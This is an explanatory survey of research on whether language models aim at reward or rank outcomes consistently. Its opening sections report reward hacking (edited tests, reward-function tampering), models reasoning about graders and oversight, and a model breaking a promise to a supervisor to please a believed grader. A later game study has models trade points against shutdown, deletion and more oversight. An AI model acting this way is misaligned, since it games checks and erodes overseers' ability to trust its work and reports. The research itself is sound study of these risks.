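Researchers have produced something similar on purpose. In the experiment described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have 52 particular biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it hadn't been trained to exploit. The only connection between the 52 behaviours was the information that reward models score them highly, so separate habits can't easily explain the result. Anthropic has since reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. A language model can therefore learn to aim for high scores from a reward model, at least when its trainers explain what reward models score highly.

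We can't tell from high reward during training which aim a model has acquired. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take some similar motives equally seriously. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current task, but a model that wanted developers to select it for deployment would also work for high scores in training. The two could behave differently when a high score makes deployment less likely.

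De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, suggests a way in which an agent could maximise something without maximising reward. The proposal concerns people and animals. In a common model of learning, an agent keeps an estimate V of how good each situation is and corrects it by:

δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward of 1. If both estimates start at 0, the correction is 1 and the sound comes to predict something good. De Font-Reaulx separates the reward's role in correcting estimates from its usual second role as the thing the agent is supposed to maximise. An animal uses light on its retina to estimate distance, and an agent may likewise use a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity that it really aims at. Such an agent would have no reason to stimulate its own reward circuits, because that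 would only give it false evidence. The learning works as long as the signal is right on average. If the hidden quantity is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, the estimates never settle on the true values.

This would make the agent a literal maximiser of something other than reward. But the agent would have to store value estimates and use them to choose actions, and a language model trained by policy gradient need not do either.

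### Reward hacking and what it is evidence of

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, says developers of large language models have met this problem more often as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks. The classic example, retold by Anthropic, predates these models. An AI learning a boat-racing game was rewarded for passing checkpoints, and it circled the same ones endlessly instead of finishing the race.

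Editing a test so that it passes and writing a program that returns the expected answers without computing them are both hacks of this kind. Turner distinguishes them from tampering with the reward itself, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. Anthropic tested for tampering in a controlled setting by training a model on a series of tasks it could game, leading up to one where it could edit its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. Most reward hacking is therefore compatible with Turner's argument, since a model can game its tasks without having reward as its goal.

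Training makes reward hacking more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found substantially more hacking afterwards. Rogero cites training runs by Alibaba's Qwen team, with and without a program that blocked hacks, as evidence that successful cheating leads to more cheating. When the team blocked some of the commands agents used to find existing solutions online, the agents tried others.

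There are two explanations for why models hack their tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* calls the first the baseline: some models trained on tasks where hacking was possible and were rewarded for it, so hacking became a habit. The second is that the model has learned to seek a high score and hacks when it expects that to raise the score. Redwood Research says this appears to be why recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hack. If the grading changes, a habit should continue for a while, whereas a model that seeks a high score should switch as soon as it learns what the new grader rewards.

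### Models that reason about how they are graded

Since 2025, researchers have found more and more text in which models discuss their graders. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the training of o3, before the model had received any safety training. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in 2025. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, the model had to report measurements that exceeded a legal limit, and it wrote that a language model might be scoring how believable its report was. In others, it wrote about possible hidden tests, or about which answers would maximise its final reward.

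Such reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both ability and good behaviour. The rise also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain it. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. Yet successful reward hacking remained very rare during this part of training, so frequent rewards for hacking can't explain the pattern. OpenAI considers thinking about feedback useful across many kinds of task.

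Incentives affected how much the model talked about evaluation. In one test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and such talk increased over training. When OpenAI changed the instructions so that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, there was no such increase.

The model's written reasoning did not always match its behaviour. In a survey about seeking power, it reasoned more and more about reward and oversight, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. Turner has warned against taking such text at face value. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Models also often hack without mentioning reward as a motive. Rogero quotes a benchmark in which 72% of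 hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, which often presented the hack as legitimate problem-solving.

Later training may change what a model writes without changing the reasons behind it. In the test with the illegal measurements, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not know whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. In a task that was impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

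Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning of this sort in a version of its model Claude Mythos 5 and reported the results in the model's 2026 system card, which describes its abilities and risks. The researchers took activations from 50 random points in each training transcript and used another network to translate them into short descriptions. Many descriptions mentioned grading although the model had written nothing about it. These translations can be wrong, so the researchers compared them with simpler probes, which broadly agreed. Awareness of a grader increased during training, mainly in coding tasks where another model judged the work. Usually it seemed to be only a belief that the work would be graded, but sometimes the model appeared to choose its words for the grader.

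The researchers then weakened the activations associated with grading while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its solutions changed little, but its reward on these tasks fell, so awareness of being graded was contributing to the score. Anthropic found much less of this awareness in transcripts from real use within the company. When the researchers rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the same habits became less common but awareness of grading fell only modestly, so something else about the training tasks was also encouraging the habits.

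### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct way to tell a habit from an aim is to change the model's information about how it will be graded and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simple version of this test, in which a model received direct instructions along with hints about what would earn reward. As reinforcement learning went on, the model increasingly followed the hints when they conflicted with the instructions. Højmark and colleagues report a similar case in which a user asked for an odd number, a line of technical data implied that the grader would reward an even one, and the model gave an even number.

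A hint in the prompt has a weakness, however. A capable model may suspect a test and act as it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed beliefs through training. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts which stated, for instance, that OpenAI's code grader rewards single quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured:

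gap = logit(rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − logit(rate when the leadership wants them)

The logit of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A positive gap means the model's choices tend to match the grader's preference. The opposing preference matters because in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often behaved as if the others shared it.

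To check the method, the team trained three copies of an open model, each to please a known party: the grader, the user or the leadership. The gaps usually showed which party a copy had been trained to please, but the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The unmodified model already leaned towards the grader, and the team thinks the training to please users had not fully overcome this.

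They then applied the method to four stages of o3's training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early stages to the late ones, whether the opposing party was the user, the leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

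| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's. Late in training, the model therefore mostly followed what it believed was the grader's preference over that of OpenAI's leadership. A test with falsified records gave a similar result. Models that have learned to hack also respond more strongly to beliefs about grading. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tasks. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed that version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The documents never mentioned the hacks it had learned. For another open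 model, Kimi K2.5, the change was only 15 points for the version that had learned to hack and 2 for the original.

These results are hard to explain by habit alone, because the two copies had the same habits before they read different documents. They are evidence against the broad claim that reinforcement learning leaves a language model indifferent to how graders score it. They also partly contradict Turner's narrower prediction. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, although it had read in the documents that the leadership wanted the task completed. But Turner's prediction also covers interference with the reward process, which the experiment did not test. Højmark and colleagues do not try to determine whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

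The experiment covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it studied copies of o3 from before safety training, which no customer ever used. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like that of a system whose goal is to do well in training and tests. A participant in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post about this evidence, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is very good at software design, which is hard to grade automatically. That skill counts against the view that such models do good work only when they expect a grader to notice.

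The late version of o3 passes part of a demanding test of utility maximisation, because someone who described it as valuing the grader's approval could have predicted which way its choices would move when its beliefs changed. But Højmark and colleagues varied only what the grader preferred, not how large the reward was or how likely the grader was to be checking. An expected-utility maximiser would have to respond to both of these in the right proportions.

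## Whether language models rank outcomes consistently

Højmark and colleagues tested for one possible aim, a grader's approval. Other researchers have asked whether a language model ranks outcomes of every kind consistently enough to fit a utility function. They usually describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the test that later studies respond to. They wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, to choose between pairs of these outcomes. Each question was a forced choice between "A" and "B". They put each question to a model 20 times, ten with the outcomes in one order and ten in the other. If the model picked the kayak over a coffee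 mug in 15 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 75% preference for the kayak.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. According to the later conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of these pairs, about 7%, to estimate the utilities. They made rough estimates from random pairs, then concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions so far.

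### From answers to utilities

To turn the percentages into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model, like the one that produces the softmax rule, but its noise follows a normal distribution (the ordinary bell curve) instead of a Gumbel distribution. Each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise, σ. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is:

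P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1.0 with noise of 0.6, and the mug has an average utility of 0.4 with noise of 0.8. The averages differ by 0.6, and the combined noise is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The model should pick the kayak Φ(0.6) of the time, or about 73%. Halving the noise in both outcomes would raise this to Φ(1.2), or about 88%.

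A computer adjusts the 1,000 parameters, two for each outcome, until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The fitted utilities then predict the model's answers on pairs not used in the fitting. Utilities can be easy to fit, but this is a real test because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance.

### What Mazeika and colleagues found

The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but their charts plot the fit against exam score rather than model size. For GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of new pairs. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to choices made by simulated coin toss, the figure was 50.3%.

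Preference cycles became rarer too. Random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, and the rate in the largest models was below 1%. That figure may not hold for every strong model. The conference version gives GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5% in base 10 and higher in the other usual bases.

To look for utilities inside the networks, the researchers also trained linear probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's activations as it processed the description. The probe's predictions were close to chance in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, but almost as accurate as the fitted utilities themselves in Llama 3.3 70B. Large models therefore contain information about how they will rank an outcome. As with the chess probes, this doesn't establish that the network compares the utilities of two outcomes when it answers.

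Three further tests asked whether the utilities behave as decision theory expects:

- The models ranked lotteries as well as plain outcomes. As exam scores rose, the gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank, including for uncertain events such as elections, where the question gave no probabilities.
- The models ranked the stages of 20 short stories with stated probabilities. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion or not, and then either gets it or burns out. More capable models tended to value the first stage according to where it was likely to lead. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work lowered the chance of promotion.
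- The models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The last figure is well above chance, given the many paintings to choose from, but the models still often named something else.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, probably because developers train them on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues point out that differences in models' beliefs complicate this comparison. A model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign little value to news of a cure, even if it cared about cancer as much as other models do.

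The best-known results concern exchange rates. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives saved or affected in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N lives) = a ln(N) + b

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. A weak preference can produce a ratio this large. If a, the slope of utility against the logarithm of the number of lives, is 0.1 for both countries, a tenfold exchange rate corresponds to a utility gap of 0.1 × ln(10), or 0.23. With a combined noise of 1, the model would choose the Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives only 59% of the time. If a were smaller, the same 59% would imply an even larger exchange rate.

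GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, the value of money that arrives in n months is divided by 1 + kn, where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. If k is 0.1, a payment of $1,080 in one month is worth $982 today, so the chooser takes $1,000 now. But $1,080 in 13 months is worth $470 today and $1,000 in 12 months is worth only $455, so the same chooser plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, if its curve hasn't changed, it will prefer the $1,000. A chooser can therefore rank outcomes consistently on a given day and still make plans that it later wants to reverse.

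Training can change how a language model ranks outcomes. Researchers used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the assembly's answers. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Wording, option order and neutral answers

A ranking would mean little if it changed with the phrasing of the question. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, unusual capitalisation, reworded questions and different option labels, and after long passages about software repair. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects big differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid, so it could stay high even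 if many neighbouring outcomes swapped places.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang compared language models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, open-ended versions and translations into four languages. They found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, were more consistent than versions with further training. They also found that the further-trained models, like the human participants, were more consistent on some topics than on others.

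The order of the options matters more than their wording in some cases. When a choice is close, GPT-4o often picks "A" whichever outcome that is, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picks "B". The effect is rarer in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money:

| Sum offered | Choice when the money is option A | Choice when the car is option A |
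|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

They interpret the middle row as indifference. On this view, a model that has no preference but must answer gives the same letter in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50% preference. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

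The improvement shows that the letter habit hides a fairly orderly ranking, but it is weaker evidence about what the habit means. GPT-4o's answers at $3,000 fit a preferential gap as well as indifference, and a small bonus would help distinguish the two. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, then $3,050 should make it take the money in both orders. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, it would have a gap. The sums in the example are too far apart to show which is the case.

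Mazeika and colleagues treat the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness, but forced choices can hide gaps in a model's ranking. Adding a third answer, such as "no preference", would show how often a model picks an outcome only because it has to. The bonus would still be needed, because a model could give the neutral answer both for options it ranks equally and for options it can't compare.

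### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied small improvements on a large scale in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied a single property of each to build a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder, shown in the accompanying slides, starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, in which the person is simply happy for ten minutes. At the seventh, they feel happier than ever before.

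Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed the checks. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. They collected 20 answers per comparison at temperature zero, ten with the options in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step. The win rate is the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. Each model therefore has 3,000 curves.

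If a model prefers some happiness to saving the alligator, it should also prefer greater happiness to saving the alligator. Ajayi and colleagues therefore count a curve as strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. They illustrate the rule with these two curves:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
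| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

One real failure occurred in GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When it compared each step of the happiness ladder with saving the alligator, the ladder's win rate fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh.

On average across 16 model set-ups, 59.5% of curves passed, with individual set-ups ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. Coin-toss choices would pass about 0.2% of the time. The failures are not due to an inability to identify the better step, because the models chose it 97.3% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

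Six of the models took the test both with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in every case but one. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This doesn't refute the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across a much wider range of models, some of them tiny. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so a small model may inherit a larger one's answers.

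A base version of GLM-4.5 scored lowest, at 10.1%. The team scored this model from its token probabilities but counted answers for the others. Probabilities rarely tie exactly, so even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. Without the base model, the average is 62.8%. The base model's low score is only weak evidence against Moore and colleagues' finding that base models are more consistent, because the two studies measure very different things.

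Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of curves about life and species and 39% about personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because life and species had only four ladders and personal freedom had three. Religion, where models also did poorly, had one.

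GPT-5.5 checked ten times whether each step in a ladder changed only the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, 9 clearly passed at all six steps, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The team kept the inconclusive ladders for the remaining checks, so some dips may be reasonable responses to an unintended change in the text.

### How both results can be true

The two studies test different degrees of precision, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Most random pairs from a list of 500 outcomes are far apart, so a rough ranking predicts them easily, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are so close that a small variation in the answers can reverse them. Even 92% accuracy would leave about 10,000 wrong predictions among all 124,750 pairs, probably concentrated among close outcomes.

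Each win-rate curve contains six moves from one step to the next, and it fails if the win rate falls on any of them. If each move had an independent 8.3% chance of being a fall, 0.917⁶, or 59.5%, of the curves would pass. Real falls are not independent, but the calculation shows that the models' average score is compatible with win rates that hold steady or rise on more than nine moves in ten.

A dip in the win rate doesn't always contradict a utility function, because the Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own noise. Suppose the fixed statement has an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The third step of a ladder has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so its win rate against the fixed statement is Φ(1), or 84%. The fourth step has a higher average, 1.2, but its standard deviation is also 1.2, so its win rate is lower, at Φ(1.2/1.34), or 81%.

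A dip that reaches or crosses 50% is more serious. Suppose a model usually prefers the third step to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to the fourth step. If it also prefers the fourth step to the third when it compares them directly, its preferences form a cycle, which no utility function fits. The slides overstate the problem by describing every dip as a cycle of this kind. But Ajayi and colleagues also report that models' win rates tend to be near 0 or 1, so many of the dips probably do cross 50%.

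### Does the strict measure punish small dips?

Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that a nearly perfect curve can fail because of one tiny drop, and added several measures to answer it. The first, isotonic R², is the share of a curve's variation explained by the closest steadily rising or falling curve. The failing curve in the table above scored 0.9996, and the average over all curves was 0.932.

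A curve that passes has an R² of 1 by definition, unless it is completely flat. Since 59.5% of curves passed, the rest must average roughly 0.83. The passing curve in the table would have that R² if its third and fourth values were 0.70 and 0.25, a fall of 45 points, so the typical failure is probably larger than a two-point dip in an otherwise smooth climb. The typical failure might still be trivial, because R² is also low for a nearly flat curve with one stray answer. A curve with a win rate of 0.05 at the third step and 0 everywhere else has an R² of only about 0.22.

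Two other measures test whether the models respond to the ladders. A statistical test found a significant rising trend in 77.2% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate with the real steps than with shuffled ones in 95.1% of cases. The models therefore respond to how good an outcome is, though with reversals.

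None of these measures counts the dips that are too large to be noise. Ajayi and colleagues define checks that would, including one for curves that cross 50% more than once, but report no results from them. Until those results are available, the safest reading is that the 59.5% figure understates how orderly the models' choices are, by an unknown amount.

The strict measure can also be too lenient. A curve that stays at zero passes, and so does one that stays at 50% because the model always answers "A". With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves passed, but only 58.0% showed a significant rising trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Some of these flat curves are sensible, since no amount of happiness lasting ten minutes has to outweigh saving a life, but flat curves pass easily. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate and lowered the share of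 curves with a rising trend. For Nano, that share fell from 86.1% to 76.8%. Part of the improvement in pass rates may therefore come from flatter curves.

### Points against penalties

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game to test whether language models rank outcomes consistently. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty: less computing power, restricted abilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. Each penalty has a grade from 0 to 10, stated in the prompt. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. Eight models each played all six versions, 50 times at every grade, for a total of 48 combinations of model and version.

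A model that weighs points against a penalty should take the 3 points when the penalty is mild and give them up when it is severe. Mikaelson and colleagues found that only 5 of the 48 combinations met their standard for meaningful coherence. In one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually chose the points less often as the restrictions on its abilities grew. In the other four, the model switched abruptly at some level of severity. Another 17 combinations showed what they call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

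The low figure partly reflects the scoring. A combination counted as coherent only if the share of points-maximising choices moved in one direction through all 11 grades, which is the ladder study's strict rule applied to more steps. GPT-4o's share changed by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its abilities increased, and the difference between its responses to mild and severe restrictions was nearly as large, relative to their variability, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But its share did not move in one direction throughout, so the combination counts as weak.

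A model can also rank outcomes consistently without showing a trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at every grade of deletion above zero and took them regardless of most other penalties. These choices fit a simple ranking in which avoiding deletion matters most, then gaining points, then avoiding other penalties, yet Mikaelson and colleagues class five of the model's six combinations as showing no trade-off. Because the prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, a model that always picks 3 may be following instructions.

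## How language models choose under uncertainty

Choices between gambles for money are easy to judge because each option's average payoff can be calculated. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave such choices to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They compared both groups with a hypothetical chooser that always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. This chooser is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises linearly with money.

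There were three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains, which reverses the best choice. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The order of the options and the explanation requested (none, one sentence or a short piece of mathematics) also varied. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

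### Reasoning models and conversational models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, chose much like the payoff maximiser. The correlation between their choices and the maximiser's ranged from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for people.

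The human figure is low largely because of the choice of gambles. Ge and colleagues modelled them on classic problems from behavioural economics, and they think their selection emphasised the ways people depart from the theory. The comparison also counts ordinary caution as an error. Someone whose utility is the square root of money values the gamble in pair 2 at 0.8 × √5,000, or 56.6, and the sure sum at √3,500, or 59.2. This person maximises expected utility by taking the sure sum, but is marked wrong because the gamble has the higher expected payoff.

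Changing the order of the options or switching from gains to losses hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects.

When the prompts showed past payoffs instead of odds, every leading model's choices moved away from the payoff maximiser's. The shift was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. People's choices moved slightly towards the maximiser's. Chance may explain some of the models' shift. In pair 1, the option with the lower expected payoff will have the higher average in close to half of all 20-payoff histories, so a model that averaged the payoffs perfectly would sometimes disagree with a maximiser that knew the true odds. Many models did come closer to the maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20.

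### What the prospect-theory fits show

To describe these choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues used prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually gives losses extra weight, and replaces probabilities with "decision weights" that exaggerate small chances. The fitted version has these parts:

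v(x) = x^σ for a gain, and −(−x)^σ for a loss

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here v is the value of an outcome and w is the weight given to its probability. For a gamble with one prize, u is w(p) × v(x). If σ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the last. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The parameter β measures decisiveness, like 1/T in the softmax rule, and has separate values for gains and losses.

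The best fit for people facing stated odds had a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79. With these values, a 10% chance counts as about 15%, and an 80% chance as about 73%. If the value of 5,000 is set to 1, the gamble in pair 2 is worth 0.727, slightly less than the sure sum at 0.733. The fit for GPT-5.1 had the same σ but a γ of 0.81, which raises the gamble's value to 0.737, above that of the sure sum.

The curves for GPT-5.1 and humans are almost identical, but the two differ greatly in decisiveness, measured by β. GPT-5.1's β was 1,000 for gains, the highest value the fit allowed, and 802 for losses. The human β was 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses, the lowest value allowed, which means people chose between losses almost at random.

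These parameters are only a rough summary. A more standard form of the theory, with one β and a separate term for loss aversion, fitted the human choices about equally well, with σ at 0.04 and γ at 0.13. Taken literally, those values describe extremely cautious people with a badly distorted sense of probability. Three pairs of gambles are too few to show which description is right.

### Training in mathematics or time to think

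Ge and colleagues suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main thing that separates the two groups. Their evidence comes from open models that exist in both forms. These are the fitted values of β when the prompt stated the odds:

| Model | Conversational: gains | Conversational: losses | Reasoning: gains | Reasoning: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
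| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The benefit did not always extend to past payoffs, where the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 dropped to 7 for gains and 0.82 for losses. The reasoning version of Qwen3 stayed above 580 for both.

The Olmo models complicate the explanation. The conversational version began as a copy of the reasoning version, made after that model had trained on worked examples, so the two shared some training. But the conversational version became less decisive with further training. Whether a model writes out its reasoning before it answers may matter as much as its training.

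Tak and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning, because their Qwen3 models can answer with it switched on or off. The researchers offered the models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and varied which had the higher average payoff. Without reasoning, models often gambled at about the same rate regardless of the averages. With reasoning, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average became higher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a similar result from earlier models, whose choices were almost completely rational with step-by-step reasoning and noisy without it.

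Asking for an explanation is less effective. Most conversational models moved towards the choices of a payoff maximiser when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, but often moved partly back when it asked for mathematics. Ge and colleagues did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and an explanation written afterwards cannot improve the choice.

### Testing the four axioms

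Tak and colleagues also tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly, on models that included members of the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families:

- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options reversed. An answer that changed with the order counted as a violation, as did a reply that the options were incomparable.
- For transitivity, they compared three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
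- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third gamble into both options reversed the model's choice.

Models of different families and sizes broke the axioms less often when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Models without written reasoning often failed even these basic tests, and Tak and colleagues consider it unjustified to use them in economic settings.

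The completeness test is rather strict, because a model that picks whichever option comes first may be indifferent, as GPT-4o may have been between the car and $3,000, though the test did let models answer "Indifferent". The prompts for the continuity and independence tests instruct the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a pass shows that it can pursue a stated goal but is weak evidence of what it would choose without one.

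When the researchers stated no goal in other tests, the reasoning models still mostly favoured the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices were less consistent in other ways. Qwen3 4B would sell small goods such as mugs for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them. People usually do the opposite, asking more to sell something than they would pay for it, and that gap loses them no money in trades. With Qwen3's prices, a trader could buy the goods from it and sell them straight back for a profit of $2.72 each.

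When drawing a red ball won a prize, the models also strongly preferred an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls to one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. A single such choice is compatible with Savage's theory, since the chooser may think the unknown urn contains fewer red balls. A chooser who also preferred the known urn when black won the prize would violate the theory.

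### Do stated beliefs explain decisions?

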